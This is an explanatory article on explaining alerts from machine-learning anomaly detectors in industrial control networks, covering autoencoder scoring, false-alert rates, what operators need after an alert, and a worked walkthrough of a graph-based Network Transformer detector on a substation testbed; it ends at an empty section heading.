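# Explaining alerts from machine-learning intrusion detectors in industrial control networks

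## Industrial control networks and how anomaly detectors watch them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and networks that runs a physical process, such as an electrical substation or a water treatment plant. Operational technology (OT) is a wider term for programmable equipment that monitors or moves physical things. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, counts building automation and transport systems as OT alongside ICS. These systems were once isolated and ran proprietary protocols. Many now use ordinary operating systems and network protocols and are linked to company networks, which gives attackers a way in. Securing the devices is slow. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, reports that industrial equipment has a lifetime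 of up to 30 years and that much of it has too little computing power for encryption. A simpler option is to leave the devices unchanged and add a detector that monitors network traffic.

Many of these detectors are anomaly detectors, which learn from normal operation and score how far new data departs from it. When the score passes a limit, the detector raises an alert. The simplest alert contains only a time and a score. It does not identify the device or connection involved, or distinguish an attack from a fault or a technician's planned work. Methods for explaining alerts try to supply this missing information. How well they can do so depends on the detector's inputs and how it turns them into a score.

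### A small substation network

A substation is a point in the power grid where equipment switches lines and changes voltage. *Self-Supervised and Interpretable Anomaly Detection using Network Transformers* (Marino, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a small substation testbed, which Idaho National Laboratory provided. In the testbed, two protection relays measure current and trip a circuit breaker when the current becomes dangerous. A meter records power quality, and a satellite clock synchronizes the devices. An automation controller polls the relays and the meter (requests their readings at intervals) and passes the results to the operator's workstation, which runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software for monitoring and commanding equipment remotely. Two network switches connect the devices. In a water works or a factory, the controller would usually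 be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators such as pumps and valves.

A switch's mirror port, or SPAN port, sends out a copy of every packet that crosses the switch. A passive sensor on that port stores the copies. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) attached their sensor the same way and stressed that it has no write path to the controllers, so it cannot delay or alter a command.

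In real substations, it can be hard to trace an alert to a piece of equipment. Koneru, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Operation and Configuration of a Real-World Bulk Substation Network*, analysed 14 hours of traffic from a 500-kilovolt substation and found 78 devices on the Ethernet network. Another 26, mostly unidentified, were behind two gateways that connect older serial equipment, and all 26 appear in packet headers under the gateways' addresses. Some of the protective devices also send their status to a group address that any device may listen to, so a capture shows which device sent a message but not which devices used it.

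### What the packets carry, and why they repeat

Modbus carries requests to read or write numbered values in a device, such as a measured pressure or a target setting. DNP3, which is used in the power industry, carries a control station's requests to a substation and the substation's replies, along with alarms. OPC UA carries named data items, with descriptions of their type and meaning, between equipment and software from different makers. Modbus over ordinary networks does not authenticate the sender by default, as Lamberts and colleagues point out, so an intruder's command can look just like one from the controller.

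Office traffic rises in the morning and falls at night as people come and go, while control traffic mostly follows a polling schedule. In *Difficulties in Modeling SCADA Traffic*, Barbosa, Sadre and Pras compared captures of 10 and 13 days from two water utilities with about a week of traffic from a small educational organisation. The organisation's traffic had a daily and weekly rhythm, but the water utilities' traffic had none and stayed at the same level for long stretches. *Passive Fingerprinting of SCADA in Critical Infrastructure Network without Deep Packet Inspection*, a 2016 study of real installations, traced about 99.4% of the SCADA communication in its data to scheduled monitoring of field devices. In the study's 500-kilovolt substation, more than 62% of packets were heartbeats, short messages a device sends to show that it is still there.

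This regularity makes anomaly detection attractive here, but it has limits. Packet rates in two of the water captures dropped sharply on one day and settled at a new level. Barbosa and colleagues attributed such shifts to large data flows starting or stopping and to changes in how many variables the system polled or how often it polled them. They suspected that ordinary events caused these changes, such as a tank filling up or an engineer loading a new configuration. Koneru and colleagues recorded a burst of activity lasting about seven minutes that looked like a batch of scheduled jobs. *A Public Network Trace of a Control and Automation System* (2019) attributed the peaks in a building-automation network to software updates. All of this activity is harmless, but a detector may well flag it if nothing similar appeared in its training data. Testbeds probably understate the problem. Ortiz,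 Rosso and colleagues studied working power, gas and water networks in *From Power to Water* (2024) and warned that artificial power-grid data tend to show simple, regular patterns.

### From packets to a score

After capture, software cuts the stream of packets into time windows and reduces each window to features, which are numbers a model can work with. Marino and colleagues used 30-second windows. *A Machine-Learning Phase Classification Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (2018) took only four features each second from a simulated Modbus network: the number of packets, their total size, and counts of the active address and port pairs (a port is a number that identifies a service on a device). Polling every 10 seconds gave these features a 10-second cycle. Marino and colleagues kept much more detail, with 16 features for every packet, including its direction, protocol, size, ports and the time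 since the previous packet.

The choice of features limits what anyone can later learn from an alert. A count of all packets on the network may reveal a flood, but not which relay received it.

Next comes training. A common model is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a compact internal summary and then tries to rebuild the input from that summary. During training the network sees only normal windows and adjusts its weights until it rebuilds them well. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), which deals with substation messages, gives the usual reasoning: the model has never captured the statistical patterns of malicious traffic, so it rebuilds such traffic badly. The size of the failure is the reconstruction error, and it serves as the anomaly score. For a window with *n* features, where xᵢ is the observed value of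 feature *i* and x̂ᵢ the rebuilt value, a standard form is the mean squared difference:

score = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Take an invented detector with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A quiet window might have the values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the autoencoder might return 0.52, 0.39 and 0.12. The squared differences add up to 0.0009, and a third of that is 0.0003. Now suppose an intruder's computer probes the relays for open ports:

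| Feature | Observed | Rebuilt | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Mean packet size | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Number of ports in use | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The sum is 0.38 and the score about 0.127, some 400 times that of the quiet window.

The last step is to set the threshold. Designers usually score normal windows that were not used in training, then choose a threshold that only a small share of them would exceed. That share is the false positive rate. In an example from Alemayehu and colleagues, a designer has 20,000 normal windows and a limit of 1%, so the threshold goes just above the 201st-highest score, which leaves 200 false alerts. Because those windows are only a sample, the true rate will exceed 1% about half the time. They calculate that the designer should allow only 176 false alerts to reduce that chance to 5%. Overlapping windows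 and changes in the plant's traffic weaken the guarantee further.

Marino and colleagues ran an ordinary autoencoder for comparison, and its results give an idea of the drift. It flagged 0.9% of the normal windows it had trained on and 3.6% of normal windows it had not seen. It also flagged 86% of windows in a packet flood scenario, but only 29% in a scenario of failed logins, which add little traffic. Neither figure could be expected to reach 100%, because the attack recordings also contain normal stretches. A lower threshold would catch more of the quiet attacks but also raise more false alarms, each of which takes someone's time.

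Other models follow the same steps but compute the score differently. Some predict the next readings and measure the prediction error, while others draw a boundary around the normal data and measure how far outside it a window falls.

### Why most detectors learn only from normal operation

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks, which are hard to get. Recording attacks requires someone to attack the plant, and Lamberts and colleagues note how hard that is where safety is at stake. Operators rarely release their own data, and labelling requires people who know the system. Data from normal operation, however, accumulates as the plant runs.

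Supervised detectors also miss attacks that were not in their training data. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) reports on several detectors for Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down but working water plant in Singapore. A supervised detector caught more than 99.93% of known attacks without a false alarm but failed to detect new ones. Four methods that did not use attack labels could in principle catch new attacks, but between 35% and 64% of their alerts were false. A third approach used a separate model for each flow meter and water-level sensor to predict its readings from its own past values. These models caught about 99.9% of the anomalies in those components with no false alarms, but they covered only those components, and a city-scale plant would need a great many models.

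Papers inconsistently call training on normal data "unsupervised", "self-supervised", "semi-supervised" or "one-class". Whatever the name, the method needs human judgement, because somebody has to vouch that the training data were normal. The autoencoder in *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) learned from 1,130,950 normal observations, which its designers selected by their labels. A working plant has no such labels, and an intruder may already be inside when recording begins. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) therefore tests eleven detectors designed to learn only from normal data, using training sets with 1% to 10% contamination. It notes that attack samples in the training set can weaken the boundary between normal and abnormal.

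Training data can also be clean but cover too few of a system's normal states. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on internet-connected devices, cites an experiment in which a model trained on two days of normal data had under 50% accuracy. Adding a third day, which happened to include new normal states, raised its accuracy above 96%.

### Network traffic data and process data

The SWaT detectors just described used process data rather than packets. Process data are sensor readings and actuator states, such as a tank level or the position of a valve. Network traffic data consist of packets, with their addresses, ports, protocol fields, sizes and timing. The two overlap, because a Modbus packet may contain a pressure reading, which a detector can use if it reads the packet's contents. Still, researchers have largely studied them separately. Among the papers in the survey by Lamberts and colleagues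 that used public datasets, 102 worked with process data, 81 with network traffic and only 19 with both, and papers on one type of data seldom cited papers on the other.

A traffic detector may detect an unknown device on the network before anything physical happens, while a process detector catches the physical consequences of an attack, whatever route the attacker took. For example, if a tank's inlet valve is open while the water is at its maximum level, something is wrong, even if every packet looked normal. McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, tested commercial products of both kinds in laboratory factories. The scenarios for the network products included an unknown device, a network scan and undefined Modbus commands. Those for the product that used stored process readings included a failed door sensor, an overheating work cell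 and an inspection station that rejected every part.

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from process data, largely because of the SWaT dataset. *Using Temporal and Topological Features for Intrusion Detection in Operational Networks* (Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schotten, 2019) describes the dataset as covering seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, with data from 51 sensors and actuators. The documentation lists which component each attack targeted, so researchers can check whether an explanation picked the right one. It also lists where each attack should become visible, which is sometimes a different place. For instance, an attack on one of the feed pumps shows up in the level of the tank that the pump supplies.

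### Terms for explanations

A black box is a model whose inner workings its user cannot follow. Most autoencoders are black boxes because they compute their scores from thousands of weights, none of which means anything to an operator. A model is interpretable by design if its parts correspond to things an operator knows, such as devices, connections or rules. Alemayehu and colleagues pair a neural network with a small decision tree, and every alert comes with a path of at most five threshold tests through the tree. The Network Transformer of Marino and colleagues organises its features by device and connection.

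A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Alemayehu and colleagues hold that where people need to understand decisions, a compact model they can read directly is preferable to a post-hoc explanation of an opaque one. The compact model can be less accurate, though. In their own tests, a tree with no size limit was more accurate than their design on two of three benchmarks.

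Attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The table above gives a crude attribution, in which the number of ports accounts for 0.36 of the 0.38 error, or about 95%. Localisation identifies the device, connection, sensor or actuator where the anomaly lies. The port count does not localise the anomaly because it covers the whole network, so an operator who learns that it was unusually high still has to find out which devices the ports belong to.

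With process data, the step from attribution to localisation looks short because each input usually belongs to one sensor or actuator. The top-ranked input therefore identifies a component, though this may be the tank when somebody attacked the pump. With traffic data, the designer must either keep separate features for each device and connection or have the analyst return to the packets in the window. Even then, the result is a network address, which in the 500-kilovolt substation could stand for any device behind a gateway.

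## What operators must find out after an alert

An operator who gets a network address with an alert still has to decide how to respond. In one attack scenario that Marino and colleagues recorded in their substation testbed, an unauthorised user logs in to the two protection relays and changes their settings, including the current level at which a relay trips immediately and the equations that determine when it trips. A protection engineer doing planned work might well produce similar traffic. If the new settings are wrong, a relay could fail to trip during a short circuit, or cut off customers when the line is healthy. Even if the alert correctly names both relays, the operator still doesn't know whether the change was authorised or how it will affect the relays.

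### From the alert to a decision

Before anyone acts on an alert, operators must find out whether it is real, where the problem is, what caused it, what it threatens, who is authorized to act, and what the drawbacks of acting would be.

Operators can't rely on the control-room screen alone to check whether an alert is real, because intruders can make it look normal. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that US agencies have been tracking a group, which they believe to be affiliated with Iran, that has attacked PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. The group connects to exposed controllers with the vendor's own legitimate configuration software, and the FBI found that it had manipulated the data on operators' displays. Joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the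 American and Australian cyber security agencies, recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

Operators may not be able to tell from a network address where the trouble is. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, interviewed three experts in ICS security, each from a different organisation. The experts said that an IP address rarely helps and that users need to know what the device does, for instance which part of the plant a remote terminal unit (a field device that relays readings and commands) controls. The panel was small and included only security specialists, who themselves advised consulting more people who run an ICS every day.

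Kopp (2021), in *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks*, divides the causes of network anomalies into attacks and faults, with faults coming from neglected or wrongly configured hardware or from human error. Software updates and polling changes, which turn up in real captures, also cause anomalies, though nothing is wrong when they happen. These causes are often hard to tell apart. Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025), in *Frontline responders*, surveyed 32 ICS security practitioners and researchers, and 30 of them picked the inability to distinguish legitimate from malicious activity as a security gap. In a second survey, of 20 professionals, nine agreed that it was hard to identify when a system had changed and how. Both surveys were anonymous and online, so the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. They had first approached ten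 experts for interviews or focus groups, but all ten declined, some because company policy kept them from discussing security in detail.

The urgency of an alert depends on what the intruder can do next. The experts on the panel said that a brute-force attack, in which someone guesses passwords repeatedly, can wait, but that an intruder with elevated privileges calls for action. They also considered any new firmware important, as well as any change to ladder logic, the program that many PLCs run.

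The authority to act may lie with someone else. In the panel's example, the operations team hears of a problem first and calls in engineers who specialise in IT, safety or maintenance. The engineers contact the security operations centre (SOC), which monitors and investigates security alerts, and the matter may eventually reach the board. The experts cautioned that other sectors may work differently. They said that a decision about an imminent danger takes hours, while one about a regulatory violation can take hours to weeks. In their experience, decisions come very late, and whether the right thing happens in time is sometimes a matter of luck. Contracts can also restrict what staff do. A respondent to the second survey by Asiri and colleagues wrote that staff may not log in to devices that belong to suppliers such as Siemens or Schneider, or install security tools on them without approval.

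### Why stopping equipment can do harm

In an office, a security team can often unplug a suspicious computer and sort out the problem later, but an industrial controller is part of a running process. Disconnecting the substation testbed's automation controller from the network would leave the relays protecting the line, but the operator could no longer see their readings. Taking a suspicious relay out of service could be worse, because the line would lose that relay's protection. In a chemical plant, stopping a cooling pump to contain an intruder could let a reaction overheat.

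A false alert can do the same damage as a hasty response to a real one. Asiri and colleagues warn that intrusion detection and prevention systems built for office networks can misread industrial protocols and set off needless emergency shutdowns.

Stopping a plant also costs money in ways that a security analyst may not think of. The experts who spoke to Nunes and colleagues said that lost production varies with the season, and that deliveries may keep arriving at a stopped plant, which must then store them somewhere. The response may require overtime, but safety rules limit how long people may work around dangerous equipment. The experts wanted software that estimates these costs in money, so that staff could compare a few hours without a PLC with the risk of leaving it vulnerable until its next maintenance. They accepted that nobody could calculate the costs correctly, and asked that each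 estimate include its uncertainty.

Waiting is also risky, since an intruder who stays on the network can do more harm. Still, plant staff are mostly under pressure to wait. One respondent told Asiri and colleagues that staff may keep a suspicion to themselves for fear of holding up work or seeming overcautious.

### What operators and security analysts each know

Nunes and colleagues first sketched detailed displays of network traffic, assuming their users would resemble network administrators. The experts told them that most people in an industrial plant cannot analyse network data and that safety engineers tend not to look at intrusion alerts. These alerts also had no connection to the plant's safety alerts.

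Security analysts may see a new pump setpoint or PLC timer value as a routine adjustment, as a respondent to Asiri and colleagues observed, while an engineer who knows the process might recognise it as sabotage. The engineer may notice an odd sensor reading but not realise that an unexpected outbound connection from an operator's display could mean that an intruder is controlling it remotely. Of the 32 respondents to the first survey, 27 chose incomplete knowledge of how systems work as a security gap, and 24 chose not knowing where to find the evidence. The table shows roughly what each side can contribute.

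| Question | Operator or plant engineer | Security analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Whether the readings fit the state of the plant | Whether the packets fit a known kind of attack |
| Where is it? | What the device does in the process | Which addresses and connections the packets used |
| What caused it? | Wear, faults and planned work | Scans, stolen passwords and malware |
| What does it threaten? | Safety, output and product quality | Other devices the intruder could reach |
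| What would acting cost? | The effects of a stop | Access the intruder keeps if nobody acts |

One respondent complained that security and field teams "do not understand each other" and communicate too little. Talking more is the obvious remedy, and a go-between can help. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for the control room of a particle accelerator, describes machine coordinators who know which machines need or are undergoing maintenance and who help operators interpret alarms. Someone in that role could quickly tell an analyst whether an engineer was supposed to be logged in to a relay.

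Companies also try to have one person cover both the network and the industrial process. This works only with training, but according to interviews cited in *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), companies often add security tasks to existing industrial jobs without training people enough. People who do both jobs have to follow sensor readings and network alerts at once, often under time pressure. Asiri and colleagues argue that this strain makes these workers more likely to miss signs of an attack that affects both the network and the process.

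### The semantic gap

An anomaly detector reports a deviation from past data, but its user needs to know what the deviation means. In 2010 the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called this the "semantic gap".

This gap exists because training teaches an autoencoder to rebuild normal windows, but not which reconstruction failures matter to the plant. In the earlier example, a port scan produced a score of 0.127, but an engineer testing a new workstation might produce the same score.

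A higher score also does not mean greater danger. When Marino and colleagues plotted the network traffic from each scenario, packet floods and scans lay far from normal operation because they add many packets, while failed logins and changed relay settings differed from it only subtly. Their ordinary autoencoder flagged 86% of windows in the flood scenario and 62% in the settings scenario. An operator who handled the highest-scoring alerts first would probably reach the flood before the altered trip settings, although the settings could well do more harm.

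An explanation can supply only part of what an operator needs to know. If attribution shows that most of the score came from new connections to one relay, the operator knows where to look. But whether an engineer had permission to connect to that relay depends on the work schedule, and the consequences of a wrong setting depend on the line the relay protects. Packets normally contain neither piece of information. This is why the experts on Nunes and colleagues' panel wanted a system that links network traffic to PLC data, safety alerts and business costs.

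### How many false alerts a day

All these questions arise for false alerts too, and there may be many of them. The Network Transformer of Marino and colleagues, combined with an autoencoder, flagged 3.36% of normal windows that it had not seen in training. With 30-second windows that do not overlap, a day has 86,400 / 30 = 2,880 windows. If all of them are normal, the expected number of false alerts is

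2,880 × 0.0336 ≈ 97 a day.

If someone spent five minutes on each, the false alerts would take up about eight hours. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, measure a detector's usability by the average time between false alarms, which is easier to picture than a percentage:

| Normal windows flagged | False alerts a day | Average time between them |
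|---|---|---|
| 3.36% (the detector on new data) | 97 | 15 minutes |
| 0.36% (the same detector on its training data) | 10 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 3 | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 3.5 days |

A false positive rate that looks acceptable in a paper can therefore be unworkable in a control room, because attacks are rare. If an intruder is active for ten minutes once a month, and a detector catches all 20 abnormal windows, a false positive rate of 3.36% would still produce about 2,900 false alerts that month. Fewer than 1% of all alerts would be genuine. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true positives.

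The figure of 97 comes from one detector on one testbed, and it could be higher or lower in a real plant. Alerts from neighbouring windows often have the same cause, so software that merged them would leave fewer to investigate. Overlapping windows would produce more alerts, and so would plant traffic that changed after the detector was trained.

In the second survey by Asiri and colleagues, 18 of the 20 respondents agreed that they often have to decide whether automated alerts are accurate. People also get used to alerts that come to nothing. One respondent said that people easily go numb when the same thing keeps happening without trouble, and then miss a small change that matters.

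### Where practitioners want help

AI-based detectors can catch attacks on industrial control systems, yet few plants use them. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) investigated why in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, using 18 semi-structured interviews with practitioners who protect these systems. The practitioners commonly performed tasks such as raising alarms when anomalies appear, coordinating the operators' response and analysing data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing an alarm, and Fung and colleagues propose designing AI tools for those tasks.

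The interviews also revealed barriers to adopting AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. To make AI tools more effective and trusted, Fung and colleagues recommend measures such as interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works.

A poster by the same team, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, describes how staff set up the detection system before an incident, diagnose and respond to alarms during it, and adjust the alarm system afterwards. Machine learning has mostly been used for setup, and the poster identifies helping with diagnosis and alarm adjustment as new uses. It lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees, and adds regulatory requirements to the barriers.

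This is the best evidence that explanation research is aimed at a real need, because it comes from practitioners whom researchers asked about their alarm work in general. Existing explanation methods may still not meet that need. Diagnosing an alarm in a plant includes finding its cause, and a ranking of inputs only shows where to start looking. The lack of trust is another obstacle because a practitioner who doubts a vendor's detector may also doubt its explanations.

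### How process alarms differ

Control rooms had alarms for physical quantities long before machine-learning detectors were proposed. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a benchmark chemical process with 22 alarms that follow basic concepts from ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm management. Each alarm has a priority and a limit. An alarm starts when the measured value reaches the limit and clears only when the value falls below the limit by more than a set margin, called the hysteresis. With a limit of 90% and a hysteresis of 3%, a tank-level alarm starts at 90% and clears below 87%, so ripples on the surface do not switch it on and off. The limit leaves the operator some time to respond before an automatic protection system acts.

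Designers choose an alarm's variable and limit in advance, so they can also decide then what the operator should do. In alarm management, they are expected to do so because an alarm should call for a response. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* treats an alarm, at face value, as a sign of a condition that the operator must return to normal. An anomaly detector cannot come with such instructions for every alert, because people install it partly to catch events that nobody foresaw.

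The right response to a process alarm is not always obvious, either. In *OperAItor*'s benchmark, a single equipment fault can set off several alarms while the automatic controllers are already at the limits of what they can compensate for. An operator who treated each alarm as a separate problem would miss the fault that caused them. At the accelerator, operators pass some alarms on to technicians because an alarm's frequency, timing or context can indicate a deeper equipment problem.

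Zhou (2021) writes in *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis* that the number of alarms has grown exponentially in recent decades because computerised systems made them easy to configure and plants did not properly review which ones they needed. According to Hu (2016) in *Advanced Alarm Monitoring Based on Alarm Data*, a good alarm system should warn operators promptly without misleading, overloading or distracting them, but many fail because of nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which many alarms arrive close together. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) points out that when automation fails, operators who have had little to do suddenly become critical.

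A network detector that raises 97 false alerts a day would add to this load, which is a good reason to send its alerts to a security analyst first. However, the analyst is the person least likely to know what the relay does.

### What governments ask for

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with other US agencies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and covers many uses of AI in OT besides intrusion detection. It lists poor explainability as a risk because staff who cannot follow a model's decision have trouble diagnosing and correcting its errors, which can lengthen recovery. The agencies advise operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output and, where possible, to explore interpretable models or tools that make its decisions easier to understand. They add that it is "an open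 question" whether current explanation techniques would be adequate for OT.

They are firmer on human oversight. They hold people responsible for physical safety and want operators and engineers involved in decisions, especially critical ones. They say plants should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Plants should also log the system's inputs and outputs so that someone can trace a decision later. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. The practitioners lean the same way. The experts on Nunes and colleagues' panel were adamant that software should make the decision easier but leave it to people, and 19 of the 20 respondents in the second survey by Asiri and colleagues wanted a human involved in detecting possible security events and in the initial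 analysis.

A human in the loop, however, needs enough information to judge an alert. The agencies warn that staff who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it, and may overlook a danger that the AI has missed. An operator who approves whatever the detector recommends provides little oversight. The guidance tells a plant to ask its vendor for an explanation but gives no test for whether the explanation is good enough. The panel asked more specifically for every alert to carry a confidence rating and a record of how the system calculated it.

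### Would fewer alerts or better records help more?

Some of these problems can be remedied without explanations. If a plant had two false alerts a week, an engineer could investigate each one by hand. With 97 a day, staff would spend most of their time reading explanations of false alerts, however good the explanations were.

One way to reduce the number of alarms is to delay them. *DAICS* (2020), which presents a detector for process data, notes that too many false positives can make a system unusable and suggests a grace time, so that technicians are told only of alarms that last for a set number of seconds. Short attacks may then go unreported. A respondent to Asiri and colleagues was already worried about brief, one-off events, and added that busy switches drop some of the packets they should copy to the sensor. Raising the alarm threshold also reduces the number of alarms, but it gives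 a careful attacker more room to do damage unnoticed. Urbina and colleagues therefore compare detectors by the damage an undetected attacker could do at the same level of false alarms.

Software can also sort alerts after the detector raises them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and other records on using AI to filter, rank, connect and add context to alerts. Asiri and colleagues object that many such efforts reduce the number of alerts and assume that the remaining ones are sound, when many of those lack the context needed to act on them. Explanations might also save time on false alerts. An analyst who sees that an alert came from the maintenance laptop can dismiss it in seconds.

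The case for better records is stronger. The panel's complaint about IP addresses was about missing information on devices, which a list of each device's type, function and place in the process would supply without machine learning. A calendar of planned work would help operators decide whether a login was legitimate. The experts also wanted the system to check firmware updates against a list of legitimate versions, though they noted this would not stop somebody from sending legitimate firmware to the wrong device.

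Neither Nunes and colleagues nor Asiri and colleagues tested whether such records would improve decisions more than explanations would. The two remedies also partly depend on each other. A list of devices is little use when an alert gives only a time and a score, because the operator has no address to look up. If an explanation gives only a gateway's address, the operator needs a record of the devices behind it to know which equipment to inspect.

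## Naming devices and connections with a graph of the network

A detector that keeps each device's traffic separate can include an address in every alert. Such detectors usually treat the network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node represents a device, and each edge connects two devices that exchange packets. Researchers have used such graphs for decades; Duque Anton and colleagues mention a 1996 system that condensed a large network's activity into graphs to reveal coordinated attacks. In their own work, they looked for intrusions among the unusual edges in emulated industrial traffic, assuming that the structure of an industrial network mostly stays the same.

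In February 2022, Marino and colleagues combined a graph with a deep neural network in the Network Transformer, which they tested on the substation testbed described earlier. Newer detectors use more elaborate models, but the Network Transformer's arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand, and its weaknesses recur in later work.

### From packets to three levels of features

The software first sorts the packets from a 30-second window by address pair. All packets between the controller and one relay, in either direction, go into one list, and those between the controller and the workstation go into another. Each list is an edge of the graph.

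It then describes every packet in numbers. Marino and colleagues tried two descriptions. One uses the 16 features mentioned earlier, such as the packet's size and ports. The other leaves out the ports and most other header fields but includes up to 512 of the packet's raw bytes, so it can reflect the contents of a message.

Next, each list goes through a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Marino and colleagues treat a list of packets much as a language model treats a sentence. During training, the software splits each list in two, and the transformer predicts the later packets from the earlier ones. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording already contains the later packets. For a numerical feature such as size, the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and real values. For a category such as the protocol, the penalty is larger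 when the model gave a lower probability to the category that occurred.

The transformer has two halves. An encoder turns the observed packets into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses these to predict the packets that follow. After training, the software needs only the encoder. Its output for a packet, written *z*, also depends on the surrounding packets, because a mechanism called attention lets the network combine information from the whole sequence. The software then adds up these encoded packets at three levels:

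connection(*i*, *k*) = sum of *z* over all packets between devices *i* and *k*

device(*i*) = sum of connection(*i*, *k*) over all devices *k* that exchange packets with *i*

network = sum of connection(*i*, *k*) over all connections

Anomaly detectors separate from the transformer raise the alerts. There is one for each level, and they learn from the sums during normal operation. Marino and colleagues tried three kinds: an autoencoder, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, and the local outlier factor, which checks whether a window lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. The network-level detector gives the first warning. The device level then shows which devices are involved, and the connection level shows which of their connections are abnormal.

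### A worked example

In the real model, each sum is a long list of numbers, but this example uses a single number. In a normal window, the connection between controller and relay has the value 4, and the connection between controller and workstation has the value 6. Then an intruder's computer connects to the relay, and the encoded packets of this new connection add up to 20.

| Level | Item | Normal window | With the intruder |
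|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Everything | 10 | 30 |
| Device | Controller | 10 | 10 |
| Device | Workstation | 6 | 6 |
| Device | Relay | 4 | 24 |
| Device | Intruder's computer | – | 20 |
| Connection | Controller–workstation | 6 | 6 |
| Connection | Controller–relay | 4 | 4 |
| Connection | Intruder–relay | – | 20 |

The network's value triples, which is enough for an alert but does not show where the problem is. At the device level, the relay rises from 4 to 24 and an unknown computer appears, while the controller and workstation stay the same. An operator who saw only the device values might suspect that the relay was faulty or that the controller was sending it strange commands. The connection level rules out strange commands from the controller, because the traffic between controller and relay is still at 4 and all of the change comes from the new connection.

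This works because each connection's sum contains only its own packets. The nodes and edges make the design interpretable in the sense defined earlier, but the numbers mean little to an operator. A value of 20 could come from dozens of login attempts or from a few commands that changed the relay's settings, and the sum doesn't show which. Marino and colleagues left explaining individual packets to future work and suggested using existing attribution tools such as SHAP to do it.

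### Detection results

The test data consisted of 6,036,046 packets from the testbed, recorded during normal operation and four attack scenarios. An attack computer called PC1 flooded both relays with packets in one scenario and scanned them for their operating system and open ports in another. In the other two, a computer called PC2 either failed to log in to the relays three times or logged in and changed their settings. As a baseline, Marino and colleagues ran the same three anomaly detectors on hand-made statistical features, also computed over 30-second windows.

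The autoencoder produced the fewest false alerts. The table shows the share of windows that it flagged with each set of features.

| Windows | Baseline | Network Transformer, 16 features | Network Transformer, raw bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, not seen in training | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| All attack scenarios | 69% | 82% | 83% |
| Packet flood | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Scan | 79% | 85% | 85% |
| Failed logins | 29% | 28% | 20% |
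| Changed settings | 62% | 51% | 60% |

The Network Transformer did better on attacks that send many packets, probably because every extra packet adds to the sums, but it had no advantage on attacks that send few. On attacks that change settings, the version with 16 features was 10 points worse than the baseline. The raw-byte version closed most of that gap, which Marino and colleagues attribute to the larger messages that a settings change requires. But it did worst on failed logins, where the other two had features that indicate remote logins.

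The results for individual scenarios don't fully support the overall figures, 82% against 69%. The overall gap is 13 points, but the largest gap in any single scenario is just under 10. That could not happen if both models had been scored on the same mix of windows, so the mixes probably differed. If each scenario counts equally, the Network Transformer with 16 features averages 65% and the baseline averages 64%.

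The normal stretches in the attack recordings also make these rates hard to judge. For example, a ten-minute recording of failed logins would have 20 windows. If the three attempts and the resulting alarms filled five of them, a perfect detector would flag 25%. A rate of 28% for failed logins could therefore mean that the detector caught almost everything or missed a lot. The rates can still show which of two models flagged more of the same recording, but not how close either came to the best possible result.

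The results also depended heavily on the final detector. With the one-class support vector machine, the Network Transformer's overall rate fell to 51% with the 16 features and 23% with raw bytes, compared with 70% for the baseline. The local outlier factor flagged 37% of the failed-login windows but also 10% of normal ones, which would produce about 290 false alerts a day.

### The devices and connections it named

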